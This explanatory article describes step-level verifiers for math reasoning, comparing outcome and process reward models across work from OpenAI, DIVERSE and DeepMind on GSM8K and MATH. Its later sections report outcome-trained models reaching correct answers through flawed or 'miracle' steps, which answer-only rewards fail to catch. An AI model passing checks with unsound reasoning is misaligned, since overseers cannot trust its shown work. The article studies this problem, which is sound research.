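# Step-level verifiers for reasoning built to raise accuracy

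## Background: judging a solution by its answer or by its steps

A step-level verifier is a model that scores each step of a written solution, whereas a simpler verifier gives the whole solution one score. Researchers developed step-level verifiers mostly on mathematics problems, to help language models reach right answers more often. A language model, here called the *generator*, solves such a problem by writing a series of steps that ends with an answer. These steps, including the answer, make up the *reasoning trace*.

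Language models solve math problems much more accurately when they write out their steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) found that the accuracy of a model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. But a longer solution also has more places to go wrong. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, an eight-step solution is right only about 66% of the time. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that the models of 2021 had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution rarely recovered after a mistake. To address this, they had the model try each problem many times and used a second model to pick the best attempt.

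### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the early work on verifiers used one or both of two collections of problems. Cobbe and colleagues released the easier one, GSM8K, along with their verifier. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, some 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes a day, which is $18.

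The harder collection is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) drew from American high-school competitions and described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. There is one pair of two yellows and there are six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The language models of the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach even 40%, and concluded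 that making models bigger would not be enough.

That forecast turned out to be wrong. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH in 2024. In the last update of *MATH 500* (2026), Vals AI's independent leaderboard on 500 of the MATH problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 96.4%, and the next two models were within half a point of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of what to do when a test no longer distinguishes between models, uses seven sets of mathematics problems, none of which is GSM8K or MATH.

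When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, errors in its answer key also start to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found label errors throughout popular benchmarks, enough to hide the mistakes that models still made. On cleaned-up versions, the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems. Scores on GSM8K and MATH from 2021 to 2024 can therefore show whether one method beat another with the same generator, but not what a current model can do.

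A program can check the final answers in both GSM8K and MATH, but no comparable program exists for checking the steps. Automatic answer checking shaped the work that followed. In GSM8K, the answer is always a whole number. In MATH, it is a short expression that the solver puts in a box, and a few formatting rules handle equivalent ways of writing it.

### Sampling many solutions and choosing one

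A generator need not write the same solution twice. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can draw one at random instead of always taking the likeliest. A hundred runs on the egg problem will then give a variety of solutions. If a single run has probability *p* of getting a given problem right, the chance that at least one of *N* runs gets it right is

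$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each sampled solution is right with probability *p* = 0.2, the chance that at least one of *N* = 10 independent samples is right is 89%. Sampling helps little when *p* is close to zero, but on many problems at least one of the samples is right, and the difficulty is finding it without knowing the answer.

Take, as an illustration, five solutions to the egg problem. They are invented, not the output of a real model.

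| Solution | Steps | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 7 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | Right |
| B | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | Right, by another route |
| C | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | 26 | Forgets the baking |
| D | 3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 7 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 | Subtracts wrongly |
| E | 16 + 2 = 18 | 18 | Right answer, wrong reasoning |

The simplest way to choose is *majority voting*, also called self-consistency: keep the final answer that occurs most often. If $a_i$ is the final answer of solution *i*, the method picks

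$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Here 18 gets three votes, and 26 and 16 get one each. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, explain why this tends to work: there are often several sound routes to the right answer, as in A and B, and they all meet there, while mistakes lead to many different places. The right answer does not even need a true majority. If 30% of the samples reach it and the other 70% scatter over a dozen values, it can still win. Wang and colleagues, at Google, tried the method on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.5% when it wrote one solution, always taking the likeliest token, and 74.4% when it drew 40 solutions and voted. The method needed no extra training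 at all.

Voting breaks down when many samples make the same mistake. If the generator forgets the baking more often than it solves the problem correctly, 26 wins, and drawing more samples only makes the wrong result more certain. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain that they added a verifier because most of the samples may be misled while a minority reason well. Voting also compares only final answers, so E counts as much as A.

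A *verifier* is a model trained to score solutions or parts of solutions. The natural way to use one is *best-of-N*, which means sampling *N* solutions, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This can select a right answer that only one sample in a hundred reached, which voting almost never can. Unlike voting, however, it depends entirely on the quality of the scores. A hybrid, weighted voting, counts each solution in proportion to its score. The case for a separate verifier is that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. That is plausible for arithmetic, but only experiments can settle how far it holds for a particular verifier.

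### OpenAI's 2021 verifier

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier in three stages. They first trained a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems to serve as the generator, stopping after two passes through the data. Longer training would have improved its single best guess but made its samples too similar to give the verifier a useful choice. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, roughly 750,000 in all, and the researchers labeled each one "correct" or "incorrect" based only on its final answer. Last, they trained a second model, by default the same size as the generator, to predict that label from the problem and the solution. To answer a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

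The verifier made a prediction after every token, not just at the end. The target for every token in a solution was 1 if that solution went on to reach the right answer and 0 if it did not. Each prediction therefore estimates how likely the solution is to end correctly given what has been written so far, which is known in reinforcement learning as a value function. This is harder and noisier to learn than a single verdict on a finished solution, and the token-level verifier at first lagged behind one that scored only the end. It later overtook that verifier and was still improving when the other had begun to overfit to peculiarities of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues hypothesised that a verifier with one prediction per solution could succeed by memorising the final answers to the training problems, while predicting at every token pushed it to judge the reasoning. Dropout, which reduces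 overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, brought the simpler verifier up to a similar level.

With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems but without a verifier, so the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. Wang and colleagues list the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K as 35% without a verifier and 55% with one. OpenAI reported in its announcement that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the same dataset, compared with 55% for the system.

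Three further results in the paper cast doubt on how carefully the verifier checked solutions. It gave no benefit when the training set was small. In the 6-billion-parameter experiments, accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall, presumably because a larger set of samples is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues and did not check the solution thoroughly.

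### Answer labels and step labels

Researchers also call verifiers *reward models*, because their scores can serve as the reward when training a generator by reinforcement learning. An *outcome reward model* (ORM), such as OpenAI's 2021 verifier, is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained on a label for each step.

Both ORMs and PRMs can score individual steps, but they are trained on different labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained both kinds to make a prediction after every step. For their ORM, the label at each step was whether that solution eventually reached the right answer. For their PRM, it was whether the steps so far were correct. An ORM's score therefore estimates whether the solution will succeed, while a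 PRM's score estimates whether the work already done is correct, and the two can disagree. For example, if the generator nearly always makes a mistake later in a problem, a correct first step should get a low score from an ORM and a high one from a PRM.

On the five egg solutions the two kinds of label come out as follows, with 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one:

| Solution | Results of the steps | Labels from the final answer | Labels for the steps so far |
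|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 9, 18 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 13, 9, 18 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 13, 26 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 7, 8, 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| E | 18 | 1 | 0 |

(The last step of D, 8 × 2 = 16, is sound arithmetic, but it comes after a mistake, so the steps so far are not all correct.)

B and C begin with the same correct step, 16 − 3 = 13. Labels taken from the final answer mark it good in B and bad in C. The first error in C is in the next step, but the answer label doesn't locate it. An ORM has to learn from many such contradictory examples which steps tend to go with failure. This is the *credit-assignment* problem, the main difficulty that step labels are meant to solve. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a later OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue that it gets worse as problems get harder. When most of the generator's solutions contain an error,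 one more "incorrect" label adds very little information. A step label shows how much of the solution was right and where it first went wrong.

Solution E has the opposite fault. Its answer label is 1, so training on final answers rewards the verifier for approving a sum that adds dollars to eggs. Cobbe and colleagues knew that their labels contained such false positives. An ORM may still give these solutions low scores, because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers and the verifier may learn that pattern. In one of the examples they chose to show, their verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a right answer, though that solution's label would not have taught it to do so.

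Step labels are harder to get than answer labels. Once there is an answer key, labeling answers takes almost no extra work, and it was feasible to collect 750,000 such labels in 2021. Labeling steps requires either a person to read each line or an indirect way to guess which lines are sound.

Li et al. built their step-level verifier purely to raise accuracy. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. also wanted accuracy, but part of their argument was about safety: people should be able to follow and check a model's reasoning.

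## Labelling steps by matching them against correct solutions

When a generator tries a problem a hundred times, some of its solutions usually reach the right answer. A program can then label the steps of the failed solutions by comparing them with the steps of the successful ones. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a system called DIVERSE (Diverse Verifier on Reasoning Step) on this idea in *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners*, the first version of the step-aware verifier paper. Training the verifier requires questions with known answers, but nobody has to write or grade solutions.

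### The matching rule

The rule assumes that if a solution ends in the right answer, all its steps are correct. If the answer is wrong, some of the early steps may still be correct, so the task is to find where the solution goes wrong. For arithmetic, the program compares intermediate results, meaning the numbers that the steps produce. It finds the longest opening stretch of the failed solution whose results match those of an equally long opening stretch of some successful solution. It labels the steps in that stretch 1 and all later steps 0. Usually this marks as wrong the first step whose result appears in no successful solution, along with every step after it.

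Written out, with $R_i(c)$ for the set of results in the first *c* steps of solution *i*, step *j* of a failed solution gets the label

$$y_{i,j}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_k(c)=R_i(c) \text{ for some successful solution } k \text{ and some } c\ge j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the rule compares sets, the order of steps within the stretch does not matter. Suppose one solution to the egg problem works out the $6 lost on the eaten eggs and then the $8 lost on the baked ones, while another works them out in the reverse order. The two solutions differ after one step but match after two, so both steps count as correct.

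Applied to the five egg solutions from the previous section, the rule gives these labels:

| Solution | Results of the steps | Labels from matching | Are the steps so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 9, 18 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 13, 9, 18 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 13, 26 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 7, 8, 16 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| E | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The 13 in C matches the start of B, and the 7 in D matches the start of A. Matching gets 11 of the 12 steps right, whereas copying labels from the final answer gets 9. Matching can't catch the error in E, 16 + 2 = 18, because the rule isn't applied to solutions with the right answer. If another solution starts with the same sum and then doubles it to 36, its first step matches E and is also wrongly labelled 1.

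The rule can also reject good steps. A failed solution might begin with 16 × 2 = 32, the value of all the eggs. This is a sensible start, but it gets a 0 if no successful solution took that route. A good step can also get a 0 when the failed solution takes two lines to work out 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and the successful ones take one, because the sets of results no longer match. If the generator never solves a problem, every step of every attempt gets a 0 because there is nothing to match against. The labels are therefore likely to be worst on the hardest problems, where Lightman and colleagues thought step labels should help most. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked a version of the number-matching rule against 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K and found that it agreed with the human label 75% of the time.

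Steps in non-arithmetic problems often have no numbers to compare, so Li and colleagues used a language-inference model, a ready-made classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Two steps count as equivalent if each follows from the other, as with "Roy is Mary's husband" and "Mary is Roy's wife". This version is stricter about order, because each step must match the step in the same position in a correct solution.

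The assumption about right answers is also much weaker outside arithmetic. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess is right half the time. One test question asks whether a llama could give birth twice during a war that lasted six months. The answer in the model solution is no, because a llama's gestation takes eleven months. A solution that puts gestation at eight months also ends in "no", so the rule would label the false claim correct.

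### The verifier and its loss

The verifier in DIVERSE is DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with a few hundred million parameters that is suited to classifying text rather than writing it. It is much smaller than OpenAI's 2021 verifier, which was by default as large as its generator. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa separately for each task, on the generator's solutions to 1,000 training questions. Cutting the training set to 250 questions lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

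The verifier makes two kinds of prediction. For the whole solution *i* it gives a probability $f_i$ that the answer is right. For each step *j* it gives a probability $f_{i,j}$ that the step is correct, which it computes from its internal state at the step's last token. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_0=\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}(y_i,f_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_1=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{BCE}(y_{i,j},f_{i,j}).$$

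Here $y_i$ is the answer label, $y_{i,j}$ is the step label from matching, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(y,p)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss for a prediction of 0.9 is about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.30 if it is 0. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_0$, is the loss an ordinary outcome reward model would minimise. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_1$, adds up the losses for all the steps, and α sets its weight.

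Solution C has answer label 0 and step labels 1 and 0. If the verifier scores the solution 0.2 and the steps 0.9 and 0.3, C adds about 0.22 to $\mathcal{L}_0$ and 0.46 to $\mathcal{L}_1$. With α = 0.1, the total is about 0.27, most of it from the answer label. For E, both labels are 1, so the step term further trains the verifier to approve a bad solution.

Li and colleagues tried α at 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept the best value. With α = 0 the step labels are not used, so the best verifier could be one trained without them. DIVERSE chooses an answer by weighted voting, with the whole-solution scores $f_i$ as the weights, and does not use the step scores in the vote. The step labels can therefore help only indirectly, by changing what the network learns and so changing $f_i$.

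### The headline results

Li and colleagues generated solutions with three OpenAI models: davinci (the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3), text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, which was the strongest on most of the tests. They used prompts with worked examples, five for arithmetic and seven for the other tasks, and did not train any of the models.

Ordinary majority voting draws all its samples from a single prompt, whose examples may bias every sample in the same way. DIVERSE uses five prompts with different worked examples and draws 20 solutions from each, 100 in all. For two commonsense tests that lacked worked solutions, Li and colleagues had the generator produce more worked examples from seven seeds and kept those that reached the right answer.

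They tested the system on eight benchmarks. The accuracies for code-davinci-002, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Kind of question | One solution | Majority vote of 100 | DIVERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 55.3 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| AsDiv | Arithmetic | 75.5 | 86.2 | 88.7 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 88.8 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 70.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 87.5 | 93.7 | 94.9 |
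| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 73.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no, several facts | 73.8 | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 32.9 | 35.6 | 95.9 |

DIVERSE set a new record on six of the eight benchmarks, all except the two commonsense ones. On StrategyQA, it did slightly worse than majority voting with the same generator. Li and colleagues suspected that the examples the model had written itself were the cause, because many of the ones they kept for yes-or-no questions would have reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

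One of the GSM8K questions shows how the verifier can overturn a vote. Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's 40, Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron, and the question is how many Siobhan has. Of the 100 samples, 33 ended in 20, which is wrong, and 32 ended in 23, which is right. In the wrong solution that the paper prints, the generator gave Aaron 2 extra jewels instead of 5. Majority voting picked 20, but weighting the votes with the verifier picked 23.

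With code-davinci-002 and five worked examples per prompt, Li and colleagues' method improves GSM8K accuracy over majority voting by 5.6 points, from 76.7% to 82.3%. The abstract reports a larger rise, from 74.4% to 83.2%, and those figures remained in the version published in 2023. They aren't directly comparable, because the 74.4% is majority voting with a different generator, Google's PaLM, and the 83.2% comes from a variant with eight examples per prompt.

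### Where the gain came from

Li and colleagues also added the parts of DIVERSE one at a time, which makes it possible to see what each contributed on GSM8K:

| Generator | Majority vote, one prompt | Majority vote, five prompts | Vote weighted by verifier | Same, with step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 18.9 | 21.3 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.2 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 81.5 |

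For code-davinci-002, varying the prompts raised accuracy by 3.3 points and the verifier raised it by another 2.3, but adding step labels lowered it by 0.8. The 82.3% in the main results is therefore the score without step labels, although the paper presents step-level checking as one of the three key ideas behind DIVERSE.

The main results mix the two versions in other places too. For davinci and text-davinci-002, the GSM8K figures are from the version with step labels, but the CommonsenseQA figures are from the version without them, even though step labels would have given a higher score there. This looks more like an oversight than an attempt to flatter the method, but it means readers can't use the main results to judge step labels.

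The result on CLUTRR, by far the largest gain, is not good evidence for step labels either. The voting verifier reaches the same 95.9% in the experiment that compares ways of choosing an answer. The GSM8K and CommonsenseQA figures in that experiment are the ones without step labels, which suggests the CLUTRR figure is too. The verifier was also the only part of the system trained on CLUTRR questions, of which it had 1,000. It may have learned how family relationships combine, and so have been solving the problems more than checking the generator's work.

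On CommonsenseQA, step labels raised accuracy with all three generators, from 75.0% to 76.0% for davinci, from 79.2% to 79.8% for text-davinci-002 and from 78.8% to 79.9% for code-davinci-002. Across CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, there were five small gains and one small loss. None of these differences is strong evidence by itself. The loss of 0.8 points is about eleven of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and a score of 82% on that many questions has a standard error of about one point, though comparing two verifiers on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this suggests. If step labels made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, five or more gains out of six would occur about one time in nine.

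Li and colleagues conjectured that code-davinci-002 already wrote such good solutions to GSM8K that step-level information had little left to add. This is plausible, but if so, the weakest generator, davinci, should have gained the most on GSM8K, and it gained only 0.3 points against 1.3 for text-davinci-002. The matching rule may offer another explanation. Step labels differ from answer labels only in failed solutions, and they are only as good as the successful solutions available for comparison. A middling generator might therefore benefit most, because a weak one produces few successes to match against and a strong one produces few failures to label. Three generators are too few to test this.

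Uesato and colleagues tried the same kind of labelling with their own generator on GSM8K, where it did slightly worse than plain answer labels.

In DIVERSE, step labels may have added at most about a point of accuracy. Nearly all of the measured improvement came from the varied prompts and from a verifier that needed only the final answers.

### Later matching methods

*GRACE* (2023) uses a different form of matching, aligning incorrect solutions with correct ones to label steps. It then uses the labels to train a model that steers the generator as it produces a solution. In a human evaluation on GSM8K, this cut the share of solutions with errors from 9.0% to 5.0%.

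*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) uses a language model for all of the matching. The model reads the problem, a reference solution from the dataset and the solution to be labelled. For each step, it writes down which parts of the reference are relevant, whether the step is correct and why. One step may correspond to several steps of the reference, so a solution that does two subtractions in one line is no longer a problem. The model also examines solutions that reach the right answer, so it might reject E. However, *SPARE* needs a good written solution for every training problem, whereas DIVERSE needs only an answer.

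The labels are much richer than DIVERSE's, but the gains in accuracy are similar. Rizvi and colleagues trained a PRM on them and compared it with an ORM, using 20 solutions per problem from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Picking the highest-scoring solution gave 80.0% on GSM8K with the PRM and 79.7% with the ORM. On 500 problems from MATH, the figures were 20.9% and 20.2%. With 256 solutions and weighted voting, the difference on MATH grew to 1.2 points (32.4% against 31.2%). On a test of spatial reasoning, the PRM was 2.0 points ahead of the ORM when the scores were used to pick a single solution, but 2.1 points behind when they were used to weight a vote.

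## Human step labels and DeepMind's comparison with answer labels

A person can read a solution step and judge whether it is sound, while a program that matches steps against correct solutions can only guess. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of step labels and answer labels on problems in ordinary language. They hired people to mark the steps, and used one dataset, GSM8K, and one language model with 70 billion parameters.

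DeepMind's researchers measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems that a system answers wrongly. *Trace error* is the share of its correct answers whose reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step, which people have to judge. The researchers reported trace error separately, partly for safety, because checking only the answers would not reveal these mistakes.

In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12. In another solution, the steps end with 1.6 litres of water in a leaking boat, but the final answer is 16, which is also correct.

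### Training the generator on solutions or on answers

GSM8K includes a written solution to every problem. Uesato and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning* to train the model to reproduce these solutions, stopping after slightly more than two passes through 7,118 training problems. They count this as process supervision because every line of the solution is a training target. This method requires hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem.

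At the other extreme, the model sees five worked examples in its prompt and no other written solutions. It then learns only from whether its own final answers are right, which takes between one and four tokens of human input per problem. The training method is *expert iteration*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that repeats two operations:

1. The current model, called the policy, writes many solutions to each training problem, and some rule picks out the good ones.
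2. The researchers fine-tune the policy on the solutions that the rule picked.

They ran five rounds and kept the best of the five resulting models. They judged this by final-answer error on the test problems, which may flatter the reinforcement-learning results a little. The three versions of the method differ in the rule:

- **Final-answer RL** samples 96 solutions per problem and keeps those with the right answer. When the policy starts from the five-example prompt, it keeps all of them. When the policy starts from the fine-tuned model, it keeps one at random.
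- **ORM-RL** also samples 96 full solutions, but keeps the one that an outcome reward model scores highest.
- **PRM-RL** builds a solution one step at a time. The policy proposes 96 versions of the next step, a process reward model scores them, and the best one joins the solution. This repeats until the policy gives a final answer or reaches 15 steps.

Solution E to the egg problem shows why the rule matters. It adds 16 eggs to 2 dollars and gets 18. Final-answer RL would accept E and might train the policy to imitate it, while ORM-RL would use E only if it outscored the other 95 solutions.

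### What the annotators did

Both verifiers are language models that predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. For the ORM, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per training problem, about 683,000 in all, and labelled each by its final answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term "outcome reward model" to this paper and notes that such models usually make one prediction per token rather than one per step.

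For the PRM, annotators saw the problem, the dataset's solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counts as a major mistake if it states something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Every step before the first major mistake gets the label 1, while that step and all later ones get 0.

Under this rule, the major mistake in solution C is the second step, 13 × 2 = 26. It treats all 13 eggs as sold, so reaching $18 would require undoing it. In solution E, an annotator should mark the only step as a mistake, even though it passes both the final-answer check and the matching rule.

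Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three solutions out of four. The researchers later dropped the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. They had also asked annotators to correct the faulty step, but stopped because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some corrections followed the dataset's solution too closely even when the model had taken a different, valid approach.

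Because their labelling budget was limited, the researchers chose only problems that the fine-tuned model's majority vote got wrong, and had annotators label three solutions to each. After cleaning, the dataset contained 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. This is a small training set for a 70-billion-parameter model, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM and fine-tuned it with a low learning rate. The PRM had therefore learned from all the answer labels as well as the step labels.

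### Results

To answer a test problem, each system wrote 96 solutions. Without a verifier, it took the majority answer and returned a random solution that reached it. With a verifier, it used weighted voting and returned the highest-scoring solution among those with the winning answer. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| How the generator learned | How the system chose | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
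|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Majority vote | 41.5 | – |
| Five examples in the prompt | ORM | 27.8 | – |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples, then ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Fine-tuning | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Fine-tuning | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
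| Fine-tuning | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Fine-tuning | Verifier with DIVERSE-style labels | 15.9 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Fine-tuning, then final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuning, then ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuning, then PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Two raters checked each solution for trace error. The low end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters faulted, the high end counts those that at least one faulted, and the main figure is the average of the two.

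Fine-tuning on written solutions produced only slightly fewer wrong final answers than training on final answers alone, with error rates of 22.3% and 23.5%. The difference is about 16 of the 1,319 test problems and could easily be chance. When an ORM chose the answer, the error rates were 14.8% and 16.6%.

Trace error differed much more. It was 11.4% after fine-tuning and 19.8% after training on final answers. With an ORM, the rates were 4.4% and 12.4%. This is expected if training on final answers rewards any reasoning that reaches the correct one. However, the fine-tuned generator was trained on thousands of solutions written by people and the other on its own solutions, so part of the gap may come from how clearly their solutions are written rather than from the kind of label.

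The fairest test of step labels for a verifier keeps the generator the same. Replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered the fine-tuned model's final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems. It lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two of the 200 solutions that raters checked. Neither difference is distinguishable from noise. Using a verifier mattered far more than the type of label used to train it, since the ORM alone cut final-answer error by a third and trace error by more than half compared with using no verifier.

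Reinforcement learning worked better with a verifier's scores than with final answers. Starting from five examples, ORM-RL reached 13.8% final-answer error and 5.5% trace error, compared with 16.6% and 12.4% for final-answer RL using the same selection method. This may seem surprising, because the ORM only estimates whether an answer is right, while final-answer RL checks it exactly. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM's scores also reflect the quality of the steps, so they tend to favor solutions with correct reasoning as well as correct answers.

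Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model most when the system wrote one solution, always choosing the most likely token. Final-answer error then fell from 41.1% to 35.0% with final-answer RL, 34.4% with PRM-RL and 31.2% with ORM-RL. When a verifier chose among 96 solutions, RL improved on fine-tuning by at most about two points. The PRM had no advantage over the ORM as a source of rewards either.

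### How far to trust the trace-error figures

For each system, the raters checked solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. They agreed on 87% of them, but most of the solutions are sound, and two raters who approve of nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For finding the first wrong step in the training data, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of solution, since a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. Human labels are therefore least reliable on solutions like E, where they could help most.

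The paper shows five randomly chosen trace errors from the model trained on final answers. The researchers would have marked one of them correct, but the rater had faulted it for a blank line before the answer.

Even so, the gap between fine-tuning and final-answer RL is probably real. Trace error is 4.8% for fine-tuning and 7.9% for final-answer RL if both raters must find an error, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough. Fine-tuning has the lower error under both standards, and the gap between the averages is roughly twice the standard error for samples of this size. The figures aren't precise enough for finer comparisons, such as 3.4% for ORM-RL against 3.8% for PRM-RL.

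Stronger models still reached right answers through wrong reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two early-2025 models trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes. The models got 117 answers right on 146 competition problems, and 58 of those answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. The students were stricter than DeepMind's raters, because they also failed solutions that guessed a pattern from a few cases without proving it. The problems were also much harder, so the figure is not evidence that trace error has risen since 2022. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws of another outcome-trained model into six types, including "miracle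 steps", where the model reaches a crucial result or the final answer by a route the annotators could not follow.

### A verifier trained on answers learned to judge steps

The ORM and PRM may have performed alike because they had learned much the same thing. On 913 steps that people had checked, Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

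Their explanation is that judging the steps is easier than judging the answer alone. To judge an answer without looking at the steps, the verifier would have to solve the problem internally. Detecting that a line doesn't follow from the previous one takes less work, and in mathematics a bad line usually leads to a wrong answer.

Some of the 85% agreement with the step labels has a simpler cause. After the first step of solution C, 16 − 3 = 13, nothing yet indicates that the generator will leave out the baking. Most solutions that begin this way may well succeed, so a good ORM gives the step a high score. That score matches the step label, which is 1, but not the answer label, which is 0. The same would happen at the early steps of many failed solutions, whether or not the ORM evaluated the reasoning in any depth.

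At the last step there are no later steps to predict, so the two labels differ only for solutions like E, which have a right answer and a wrong step. The researchers checked the last steps separately and found the same pattern. But the 913 steps come from only 162 solutions, so they can have included only a few cases of this kind. The drop in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% is better evidence, because trace error counts only solutions with right answers, and a verifier that used only the answer could not have told which of those contained a wrong step.

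Later work supports part of this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, took solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. Their ORMs then became much worse at identifying the answer as right, so they had been using the steps. On the original solutions, though, the ORMs predicted "right" more often than the PRMs did, and therefore approved more flawed reasoning. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also warns that ORMs tend to score intermediate steps too low.

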